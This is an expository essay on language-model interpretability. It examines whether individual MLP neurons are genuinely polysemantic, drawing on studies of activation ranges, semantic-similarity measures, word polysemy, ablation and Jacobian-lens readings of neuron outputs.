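|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 84% | 2% | 3% |
| 6 | 98% | 16% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% | 33% |

Above an activation of 8, only about one firing in 370 belongs to B. Someone who read 20 of these firings at random would have a 5% chance of seeing B, and reading only the 20 strongest would lower that chance. The neuron would seem to detect only A, even though it fires on every instance of B.

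Sampling beyond the highest activations helps only if the sample reaches low enough to include B. If the highest activation is 12, Foote's threshold of 75% of the maximum is 9, which admits 16% of A's firings and 0.003% of B's. Whether PRISM's top 1% of excerpts includes B depends on how common A is. If A occurs in 3% of excerpts, its stronger instances fill the top 1%, but if A and B each occur in 0.2%, the top 1% has room for nearly all the instances of both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the range their descriptions cover.

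The idea that concepts occupy separate ranges of a neuron's activation comes from *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, in which Haider and colleagues recorded activations in Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on texts with known labels, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or technology. For each label, a neuron's activations were roughly normally distributed. In the neurons that responded most strongly to a label, the distributions for different labels had different means and limited overlap. In one Llama neuron, typical technology stories were about computer chips, while those near the upper end of the technology range leaned towards business and those near the lower end leaned towards sport and world affairs.

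However, these units are coordinates of the hidden state that a layer outputs, not MLP neurons. Each coordinate sums many contributions, so it tends to have a bell-shaped distribution over almost any group of texts. A ReLU neuron is at exactly zero on much of its input, so its activations as a whole cannot be normally distributed, though its firings for a given concept might be. The example with means of 8 and 5 therefore shows what could happen in an MLP neuron, but the study does not establish how often it does.

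The ranges are also not fully separate. Activation distributions overlapped more in units that responded less strongly, and in the early layers of GPT-2. Haider and colleagues tested the separation by setting activations to zero only when they fell inside the range for one label. In Llama, doing this to 30% of the units for one news category lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points on that category and by 48 points on the others. Zeroing the same units entirely lowered accuracy on the other categories by 66 points. The ranges carry information about the label, but the other categories would have lost much less accuracy if the ranges hardly overlapped.

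The use of hidden-state coordinates also weakens the study's finding that the GPT-2 units most active on positive film reviews overlap with those most active on negative ones about twice as much as would be expected by chance. A few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values on almost any text, so ranking by size puts them near the top for every label. Some of the overlap may therefore come from units that respond to neither kind of review.

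### Dependence on the corpus

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, an older Google language model, could appear to encode one simple concept when it in fact encoded something far more complex. The same illusion arose for combinations of neurons. They traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

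A narrow corpus can create such an illusion for the neuron with means of 8 and 5. When A and B are equally common, B makes up 0.3% of the firings above 8. When B is 100 times as common as A, it makes up 21% of them. If the corpus contains no A, all of the strongest examples could be B. A researcher with court filings and another with personal letters could both describe their evidence correctly and still reach different conclusions about a neuron that responds to contracts and regret.

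Broader corpora reduce the problem but do not remove it. Choi and colleagues combined chat with web text for this reason, and *NeuronScope* also uses both. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that concepts derived from top examples are tied to the corpus and that the method may miss rare patterns. Finding only one meaning for a neuron therefore does not rule out a second, since a search of different text may reveal it. A second meaning found in one corpus still counts even if another corpus has no examples of it.

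Tests on texts chosen for their content, such as those of Huang and colleagues, do not depend on how often a concept occurs in a corpus, but they can only check concepts that someone has already proposed. To test whether a neuron responds to both contracts and regret, a researcher would gather many examples of each, varied in wording and chosen without reference to the neuron. The comparison texts should include close alternatives, such as court judgments and expressions of grief without regret. If the neuron fires on most of the contracts and most of the expressions of regret, but on few of the comparison texts, the first premise holds for that neuron.

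## When two concepts count as distant

The second premise is that the neuron's concepts are distant, which can mean either dissimilar or unrelated. Cars and bicycles are similar because both are vehicles. Cars and gasoline are less similar but more closely related, because cars run on gasoline. Resnik (2011) uses this example in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* and treats similarity as a special case of relatedness. Budanitsky and Hirst (2004) adopt the same view and note that some authors use "similarity", "relatedness" and "semantic distance" interchangeably. Legal contracts and regret are dissimilar, since a contract is a document and regret is an emotion, but they could still be related, because people who break agreements often apologise.

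### Position in a taxonomy

WordNet, a hand-built electronic dictionary, groups English synonyms into concepts and links each concept to a broader class. A dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on up to "entity". Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed a measure of similarity for hierarchies of this kind:

similarity = 2 × N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + 2 × N₃)

N₃ is the number of classes from the top of the hierarchy down to the most specific class that both concepts belong to, counting both ends. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of steps from each concept up to that class. The score is 1 for identical concepts and approaches 0 for concepts that share only the top of the hierarchy.

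Dogs and cats share the class "carnivore". The documentation for Wn, a programming library for such dictionaries, lists a path in which "carnivore" is the twelfth class from the top. Dogs and cats are each two steps below it, so their similarity is 24 / (2 + 2 + 24) = 0.857. *Sample usage for wordnet*, from the documentation for the language-processing library NLTK, gives the same value. The score for dog and cookbook below comes from a programming tutorial published by Packt, and the score for the two dog breeds follows from the formula.

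| Pair | Closest shared class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| corgi, dalmatian | dog | 0.93 |
| dog, cat | carnivore | 0.86 |
| dog, cookbook | whole object | 0.38 |
| hit, slap | none | 0.25 |

By this measure, hitting and slapping are further apart than a dog and a cookbook. This is because nearly all nouns in WordNet descend from "entity", but its verbs form many separate hierarchies. Wn counts 573 verbs that are at the top of a hierarchy. "Hit" and "slap" belong to different hierarchies, so NLTK joins them under an artificial root. That makes N₃ equal to 1, and the score then depends only on how far each verb is from the top. *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (2024) accordingly describes such measures as most appropriate for nouns. Wu and Palmer had anticipated this problem. They noted that "hit" involves motion, force and contact, and they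 compared verbs separately in each of these domains before combining the results.

The measure also treats every step as equally long. In WordNet, "rabbit ears" is one step from "television antenna" and "phytoplankton" is one step from "living thing", though the second pair is much further apart in meaning. Resnik therefore measured similarity by the rarity of the shared class c, as −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability that a noun in a large body of text belongs to c. A nickel and a dime are both coins, while a nickel and a credit card share only the broader class "medium of exchange", so the two coins score as more similar. Whether depth in the hierarchy should count at all is also open to doubt. Wang and Hirst (2011), in *Refining the Notions of Depth and Density in WordNet-based Semantic Similarity Measures*, found that the intuition for using depth does not always hold when tested.

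### Human ratings

Researchers usually judge these measures by how well they match human ratings. Resnik used a 1991 experiment in which 38 students rated 30 pairs of nouns from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (the same meaning), and repeated it with ten people. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. On the 28 pairs that WordNet covered, individual raters in the second group correlated on average at 0.90 with the first group's ratings. Resnik's measure reached 0.79, and counting steps in WordNet's hierarchy reached 0.66.

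The high agreement between the groups comes largely from the easy pairs. Both groups rated "car" and "automobile" about 3.9, and "noon" and "string" less than 0.1. They differed more in the middle of the scale, where any line between close and distant concepts would have to fall. The students gave "crane" and "implement" an average of 1.7, but the second group, whose members may have been thinking of the bird, gave the pair only 0.3. The raters also saw single nouns without context, whereas someone studying a neuron has to compare whole passages.

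### Comparing descriptions as vectors

Taxonomies contain no entry for "sentences in which someone regrets a decision". To compare concepts like this, researchers use an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

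*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* applies this to the five descriptions it produces for each neuron. Its polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over all ten pairs of descriptions, and a low average counts as a sign of polysemanticity. But the average can hide a single unrelated concept among several similar descriptions. Suppose two descriptions of the same concept have a similarity of 0.9, and two of unrelated concepts have 0.1. A neuron with four descriptions about contracts and one about regret scores (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.58. A neuron with five loosely related descriptions, each pair at 0.58, gets the same score.

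Any fault in the descriptions also affects the score. The descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", included numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The numbers and the articles may belong together, although they sound unrelated, because "a" and "one" mean much the same in "a week" and "one week". In PRISM's small check against human judgement, one of the paper's authors rated six sets of clusters for how mixed they seemed, and the ratings correlated highly with the automatic scores.

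*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) embeds the examples that activate a neuron instead of using descriptions. It splits the examples into two clusters and measures how much the clusters' combined vectors differ. In a user study, this measure performed better than an alternative based on how much clearer each cluster was than the whole set. But an algorithm set to find two clusters will find two even among pictures or sentences of a single kind, so the result depends on how much difference counts as a second concept.

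### Cut-offs and grain

Each of these measures gives a number, and researchers have to choose the value below which two concepts count as distant. With a Wu-Palmer cut-off of 0.9, dogs and cats count as distant, but corgis and dalmatians do not. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 makes dogs and cats count as close, and lowering it to 0.3 makes dogs and cookbooks count as close too.

The similarity score depends on how finely the taxonomy divides things. WordNet lists corgis and dalmatians directly under "dog". ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, lists dachshunds and terriers as types of hunting dog. If "hunting dog" is one level below "dog", a corgi and a dachshund have a similarity of 28 / (1 + 2 + 28) = 0.90. Without the intermediate class, they would score 0.93. With a cut-off of 0.92, adding that class to the taxonomy would make the corgi and dachshund count as two concepts instead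 of one, although nothing about the dogs or the neuron has changed.

A neuron that fires on corgis and dalmatians may be responding to one concept or two, depending on how it responds to other dog breeds. If it fires on every breed, the single concept "dog" describes it. If it doesn't fire on poodles or terriers, "dog" is too broad, and the neuron responds either to two breeds or to something that only those two share. Even if it does respond to two breeds, they are not distant concepts, so the neuron would be weak evidence that unrelated concepts share space.

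Some languages also divide meanings more finely than others. Wu and Palmer took 157 sentences with "break" as the main verb from a collection of American English, and one of them translated these into Chinese using 68 different verb expressions. Mandarin has no general verb for breaking, and its speakers specify the action and the resulting state, such as hitting something into pieces. A neuron that fires on all 157 sentences responds to one concept if we classify the sentences by their English verb, but to dozens if we classify them by their Chinese verbs.

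### One word with two meanings

Words with several meanings pose a similar problem within English. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about loans and about rivers might be responding to the word itself, before the model has distinguished its meanings, rather than to two distant concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how often this happens (polysemy is the linguistic term for a word having several meanings).

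They compared neuron activations between pairs of sentences, in a 2 × 2 design that varies the word and the meaning separately:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | A: "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | B: "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | C: "bank" (money) and a synonym | D: "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people have tagged each word with its WordNet meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), with two meanings each and an average of about ten sentences per meaning. They recorded the activation of every neuron in each MLP layer at the word's last token, then measured how much the activations overlapped, mainly by cosine similarity.

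From the average overlap in each cell they calculated the lexical contribution ratio:

R = (B − C) / (A − D)

The numerator is the extra overlap from sharing a word rather than a meaning, and the denominator is the full range between sharing both and sharing neither. Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount w to the overlap, that sharing a meaning adds m, and that the two effects simply add up. Then B − C = w − m and A − D = w + m, so

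R = (w − m) / (w + m)

R is therefore 1 if only the word matters, 0 if word and meaning matter equally, and negative if meaning matters more. The share of the overlap that word form explains is w / (w + m), which equals (1 + R) / 2 rather than R. When R is 0.5, word form contributes three quarters of the range.

Two sentences with the same word but different meanings overlapped more than two with different words but the same meaning. This held in all nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the same-meaning pairs. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which means the word's share fell from 87% to about 65% by the formula above. Most of the drop came in the first five layers. A repeat with Wikipedia sentences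 for 20 nouns gave higher values of R in GPT-2, falling from 0.98 to 0.57.

Much of this effect may come from the model's input. Two occurrences of "bank" start from the same learned vector, whatever they mean. For GPT-2, R is already 0.71 when computed on those starting vectors alone. It rises to 0.74 in the first layer and is below 0.71 in every later layer. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so its neurons' responses at "bank" cannot depend on the words that follow. If a sentence begins "The bank" and mentions a loan only later, those responses cannot yet reflect the meaning. BERT uses the words on both sides, and its R fell further, to 0.21 in the last layer.

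### Neurons that ignore the meaning

Overlap is measured across a whole layer, so to find out what individual neurons do, Ait Hou and Hwa gave each neuron a sense selectivity index for each word. The index is the difference between the neuron's average activations for the word's two meanings, divided by the pooled standard deviation of its activations. If a neuron averages 5 for the money bank and 2 for the river bank, with a standard deviation of 1, its index is 3. They called neurons above 2 sense-selective, and neurons below 0.5 sense-blind if their activation was above the median. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

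A neuron can be sense-blind without detecting one particular word. A neuron that fires on all nouns, for example, would also fail to distinguish the two meanings of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa looked separately for neurons that fire consistently on one word and more strongly on it than on others. Of these form detectors, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% sense-selective. The selection criteria favour sense-blind neurons, because a neuron that fires at a steady level on every use of a word is unlikely to distinguish its meanings.

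They also applied standard polysemanticity scores to their dataset. For the neurons these scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word form and did not involve a genuinely different concept. The dataset contains only words with several meanings, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary text. Shared word forms may still affect the scores there, because more than 80% of common English words have several meanings.

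Next, they trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recover information from different groups of neurons in GPT-2. Probes on sense-selective neurons identified the right meaning 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9% for sense-blind ones. Probes on all three groups identified which word was present about 85% of the time. Some of the gap in identifying meaning is expected, because the groups were defined by how well each neuron separates the meanings. On the 20 Wikipedia nouns, where Ait Hou and Hwa defined the groups differently, probes on the less selective neurons still identified the meaning 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter. Guessing the most common meaning may account for part of the 83.6%, but neurons that seem sense-blind individually may also carry information about meaning together.

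To see whether the model relies on the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages. They then measured the change in GPT-2's perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. The results cover 53 words:

| Neurons replaced | Change on text with meaning 1 | Change on text with meaning 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning 1 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
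| Selective for meaning 2 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing neurons selective for one meaning mainly harmed the model's predictions on text with that meaning, while replacing sense-blind neurons had little effect on text with either meaning. But only the figure of 2.62 clearly stands out. Replacing random neurons changed the perplexity on meaning 1 by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from replacing neurons selective for it. Replacing sense-selective neurons also lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling the meanings apart by 8 percentage points from 73%, while replacing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point. In models of up to 345 million parameters, the change in the model's whole set of predictions was three to five times larger for sense-selective neurons than for the other groups, but in models with 12 to 13 billion it was only 1.2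 to 2.1 times larger.

The problem persisted in sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to split neurons into cleaner units. Depending on the layer and the model, 18% to 36% of the autoencoder features active for a word fired about equally for both of its meanings. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same proportions, so adding features does not by itself separate the meanings.

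Ait Hou and Hwa's main example of such a feature is less convincing. It fires on 47.5% of all inputs, and about equally for both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes word form. But a feature that responds to "foot" and "church" alike cannot be a detector for either word, and it may represent something that most of these sentences share.

### How much of the problem word form explains

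Ait Hou and Hwa also corrected the standard polysemanticity scores by subtracting the expected effect of word form from form detectors. In GPT-2, this reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in the seventh layer and an average of 10.4% across layers, so most kept their label. They call these figures conservative lower bounds because they corrected only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

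The distance between the paired meanings is also less certain than it appears. Ait Hou and Hwa required a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.50, and the pairs they kept scored between 0.10 and 0.22. But 62% of the words are verbs, for which a low score is weak evidence of distance, as with "hit" and "slap". Some of the verb pairs could have closely related meanings, and a neuron that responds similarly to both verbs might be responding to a meaning they share. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering of the four cells when they varied the cut-off between 0.35 and 0.65, but lowering it to 0.35 could not have removed any pair, since none scored above 0.22.

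More importantly for the second premise, the study concerns pairs of concepts that share a word. It does not explain a neuron that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, or one that fires on contracts and regret in passages with no vocabulary in common. A shared word is also a poor explanation for the neurons described in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and for each found many neurons that fired on the full term but not on other two-word phrases with the same first or second word. These neurons also fired on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, and the words "social" and "security" cannot account for those firings.

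### Pairs with a hidden link

A shared word is easy to notice, but an observer may not know enough to see other links. Resnik's measure rated tobacco and horse as more similar (8.26) than tobacco and alcohol (7.63), because "horse" is slang for heroin and WordNet classifies both tobacco and heroin as narcotics. Resnik treats this as an error because it relies on the wrong meaning of "horse", but adds that the class "narcotic" might deserve a high weight in a newspaper article about drug dealers. Someone who did not know the slang would call a neuron polysemantic if it fired on "tobacco" and "horse" in such articles.

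Two passages may also have the same likely next word. A lease might state that the tenant is liable for any damage, and a letter might apologise for any damage. Suppose a neuron fires on "any" in both and raises the score of "damage". It would seem to respond to both law and regret if we looked only at the preceding text, but its effect could be described as a single function, predicting "damage". If that is its function, it should stay silent on contracts and apologies where "damage" is an unlikely next word. The "John" neuron in the next section may be an example of this in a real model.

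Two concepts can share an origin and still be distant. English speakers named the lifting machine "crane" after the long-necked bird, but this history does not make the machine more like the bird. A neuron's responses can also have a history, as with the neurons, described in a later section, that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself". That history may explain how a neuron came to respond to two things, but they count as one concept only if they still share a property that the neuron detects.

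The opposite mistake is to accept any link that comes to mind. Almost any two things have something in common. A dog and a cookbook, for example, are both physical objects. A proposed link is useful only if it predicts responses that nobody has yet checked. If a neuron fires on contracts and regret because both involve an obligation, it should also fire on unpaid debts and broken promises, but not on contract clauses that only define terms or on regret about bad weather. If it fails these tests, "obligation" does not describe the neuron.

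"Unrelated" can therefore mean that two concepts share nothing relevant, or only that the observer doesn't know what they share. A low similarity score shows only that two named concepts are far apart under a particular taxonomy or embedding model. Calling a neuron's responses unrelated is a stronger claim, because it rules out any shared property that would explain them, including properties that have no name. Failing to think of such a property is weak evidence that none exists. Olah and colleagues had better evidence for the cat-and-car neuron, because the images they generated showed parts of cats and cars rather than a shape common to both. The closest equivalent for a language model is to remove the proposed link from the text and check whether the neuron still fires on both concepts. For example, contracts and apologies could be rewritten so that they share no words, likely next words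 or mention of obligation.

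## What the model does with each firing

The third premise is that the neuron's firings on contracts and on regret both contribute to the model's processing. The model might use only one of them. Each firing adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector, w_out, to the residual stream, but this has no effect if no later layer responds to it or if another neuron adds a vector that cancels it. Researchers can test the premise by removing the neuron's output and measuring what changes, or by working out which predictions w_out promotes.

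### Removing a neuron's output

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with some other value and leaves the remaining neurons alone. In the simplest version, which *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses, the other value is zero. For a chosen set N of neurons in a layer,

a_j ← 0 for every neuron j in N

and the rest of the model then runs as usual. The more its predictions change, the more it depended on those neurons.

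Setting a neuron's activation to zero can remove more than its response to the concept being studied. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on ordinary text and 5 on contracts. Setting it to zero removes five times w_out, although only two times w_out is specific to contracts. Mean ablation replaces the activation with an average instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calculates a separate average for each token position, over altered versions of a task's prompts. Counterfactual ablation uses the neuron's activation on one particular alternative input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this method because zeros and averages can both push activations outside their normal range. It is then hard to tell whether the model needed the neuron or was disrupted by an unusual value.

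For each domain of tasks, that study ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that seemed to contribute most to correct answers. The main result under all three methods was that a domain's own neurons mattered more to it than other domains' neurons did. With counterfactual ablation, removing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on the others.

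Counterfactual ablation can miss the effect of a shared neuron. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on both a contract and an apology, replacing one value with the other changes nothing, even if the model's output depends heavily on the neuron in both cases. The alternative input must therefore be a text on which the neuron does not fire.

Ablating the neuron supports the third premise only if it makes the model worse at predicting both legal terms in contracts and expressions of regret in apologies. Ait Hou and Hwa ran this kind of experiment on the two meanings of words such as "bank". If only the predictions in contracts get worse, the neuron's firing on apologies may not affect what the model predicts.

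Several neurons may also be able to do the same job, so removing one may have no visible effect even though it normally contributes. A large effect from ablating a single neuron is therefore better evidence about its role than no effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore tests groups. One group of nine neurons, spread over seven layers, handles the plural ending "-s". The study kept each of the group's 512 possible subsets in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model.

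### Reading a neuron's output

Ablation measures how much a neuron matters but not what it adds, so researchers look at w_out for that. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context changes only how much of w_out the neuron adds.

For a neuron in the last layer, reading the vector is easy. The model converts its final residual vectors into token scores with a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, so multiplying w_out by W_U shows which tokens the neuron promotes. In earlier layers, the layers that follow may transform what the neuron has written. An older method, the logit lens, ignores this and applies W_U directly. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates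 the average effect of the later layers:

1. **Measure the effect of small changes.** Take the residual vector h at layer ℓ and token t. Calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change each number in the final residual vector, both at token t and at every later token t′. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix.
2. **Average over contexts.** Average the matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training data. The result is one matrix for each layer:

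   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

3. **Convert to tokens.** Multiply the vector v that is to be read by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and multiply it by W_U:

   scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ v)

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones v tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and Sofroniew's team mostly set v to the whole residual vector, while Shone and Dunlap set it to the output vector of a single neuron.

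Consider again a residual stream with two dimensions and a neuron with w_out = (0, 2). Let J_ℓ have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), so that J_ℓ w_out = (1, 2). Without the rescaling, a vocabulary of three tokens would receive these scores:

| Token | Its row in W_U | Score for w_out | Score for −w_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| river | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| John | (−1, −2) | −5 | 5 |

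This neuron promotes "blue" when its activation is positive and "John" when its activation is negative. Interpreting a gated neuron therefore requires knowing the sign of its activation in the text being studied.

Averaging over contexts separates a vector's general tendency to produce a word from its use in one passage, but it can hide a rare use. Suppose w_out raises the score of "sorry" by 6 in the 1% of contexts where someone is apologising, and has no effect on it elsewhere. The average effect is 0.06, so "sorry" would appear far down a list of words ranked by average effect. Ablating the neuron on apologies would reveal the effect.

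The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, so it misses phrases such as "breach of contract". Its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to certain token positions that distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original lens did.

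### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to reconsider the objection that a single neuron fires on many unrelated inputs. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream, then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

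A neuron's output vector could promote both "tenant" and "sorry". Whenever the neuron fired on a lease, it would also push the model towards an apology, and the rest of the network would have to correct for that. Shone and Dunlap's evidence suggests that this kind of mixing is rare.

Two of their other results support the use of output vectors. The vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a reading does not depend heavily on the neuron's layer. Although the model spreads a fact over many neurons, those neurons generally represent concepts related to it. In Part 2, they steered a model's behaviour by adding neurons' output vectors to the stream, and this worked about as well as using vectors trained for the purpose. Later layers can therefore respond to these vectors. This does not show whether they respond at the strength with which a neuron normally fires, because researchers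 choose the strength when steering.

The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. It may also be too low if the lens fails to detect some second concepts, either because no single token names them or because they matter only in rare contexts.

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". Choi and colleagues' automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

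The neuron is gated, and its gate is open (g · x is positive) only when u · x is negative. Its activation is then negative, so its contribution corresponds to the tokens the lens lists for −w_out. "John" would be near the bottom of the list for w_out, like the "John" in the table above.

This neuron responds to text about computer security and text about the Bible, which are distant concepts, but its output has the same function in both cases, predicting "John". It satisfies the third premise because it contributes to the answer both times, but it is weak evidence for the second because the two prompts have the same next word.

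"Predicts John" is itself a hypothesis that could be wrong. If it is right, the neuron should also fire when the answer is John Lennon, but not when it is Mark, who wrote the second Gospel, or a password cracker with another name. The hypothesis also doesn't explain how the model distinguishes the two Johns, which share only a name. The model must continue with "the Ripper" in one case but not in the other, so the information that separates them has to come from elsewhere in the stream.

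Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) describes a similar error with a neuron for the Titanic. In many of the cases where the neuron seemed to be doing unrelated jobs, it was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

### Different concepts on different occasions

A neuron can add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, but never both at once, if its activation changes sign. The neuron described earlier adds w_out when it fires positively on computer code and −w_out when it fires negatively on expressions of time.

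Later neurons can use the same vector differently, even when its sign is the same. Suppose a shared neuron writes to the first axis of a three-dimensional stream, while other neurons write "legal document" to the second axis and "personal letter" to the third. Two later ReLU neurons read the stream, each with a bias of −1.5. The contract neuron has input weights (1, 1, 0), and the regret neuron has (1, 0, 1).

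| Text | Stream | Contract neuron | Regret neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Apology | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contract, shared neuron ablated | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Apology, shared neuron ablated | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The contract neuron and the regret neuron each fire only if the shared neuron fires. The shared neuron therefore contributes to both concepts, but it adds exactly the same vector each time, and the other two axes distinguish the two cases. Discovering this requires tracing which components use the vector in each text, because w_out alone does not show it.

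### Modes

Tigges and colleagues traced such connections in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. They identified the earlier components that drove individual firings of a neuron and the later components that used its output. They then grouped firings with similar circuits into modes, which are sets of contexts in which a neuron fires for the same reason and with the same effect.

Unlike the grouping methods in the section on finding contexts, this one also uses what happens after the neuron fires, and the similarity of the texts is secondary. In the example above, the contract and the apology would belong to different modes because different neurons use the neuron's output in each case. If a neuron fired on a lease and a letter and led the model to "damage" by the same route in both, the two firings could form one mode despite their different topics.

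Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few. Tigges and colleagues still write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

One neuron fires mainly for Colorado and occasionally for tornadoes. The two concepts may be related, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado" and Colorado has tornadoes. If spelling is the link, the neuron might also fire on "avocado" or "bravado". If weather is the link, it might fire on blizzards in the Rocky Mountains. If it fires on none of these, the case that it responds to two separate concepts is stronger.

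The Colorado neuron also shows how a neuron can respond mostly to one concept and still be polysemantic. Suppose a neuron fires on Colorado 99 times for every time it fires on a tornado, and each firing has an equal effect on the output. Colorado then accounts for 99% of the neuron's total effect, but in a report about a tornado, the tornado firings account for all of its effect. A summary of the neuron's average role can leave out the rarer concept even when the model uses it.

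The model must be able to separate a neuron's different modes of firing, and Tigges and colleagues present two case studies of circuits that do so. What a firing means depends on how the neuron interacts with other components, as in the example with three axes. If other neurons supply the context, the model can still distinguish the concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to.

### Whether the method would find order anywhere

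Tigges and colleagues compared real neurons to random directions in activation space, because a procedure that traces circuits, clusters them and asks a language model to describe the clusters might produce tidy results for almost anything. A direction that mixes the Colorado neuron equally with a neuron for legal damages would fire strongly for either one, and a direction that mixes hundreds of neurons would fire for a much wider range of reasons. If such directions had as few modes as real neurons, the small number of modes would be a product of the method rather than a property of the model.

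They also tested whether written descriptions of the neurons predict their behaviour, in three ways:

- **Detection.** With a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires in a given passage, compared with random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be restored. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation would win back 0.08, for instance, this would recover about 0.058.
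- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most relevant to the third premise. A score based on how much damage a simulation repairs gives more weight to the firings the model depends on, unlike the correlation OpenAI used in 2023. The detection test is less demanding because random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad.

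Cammarata estimates, more informally, that in another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

His unit is also smaller than a neuron. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would meet that condition in 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated.

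### Strong and weak firings

Both Goodfire studies give more weight to strong firings than to weak ones. Tigges and colleagues justify this with an ablation experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. A component called the router selects a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always active. The selected experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations at each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

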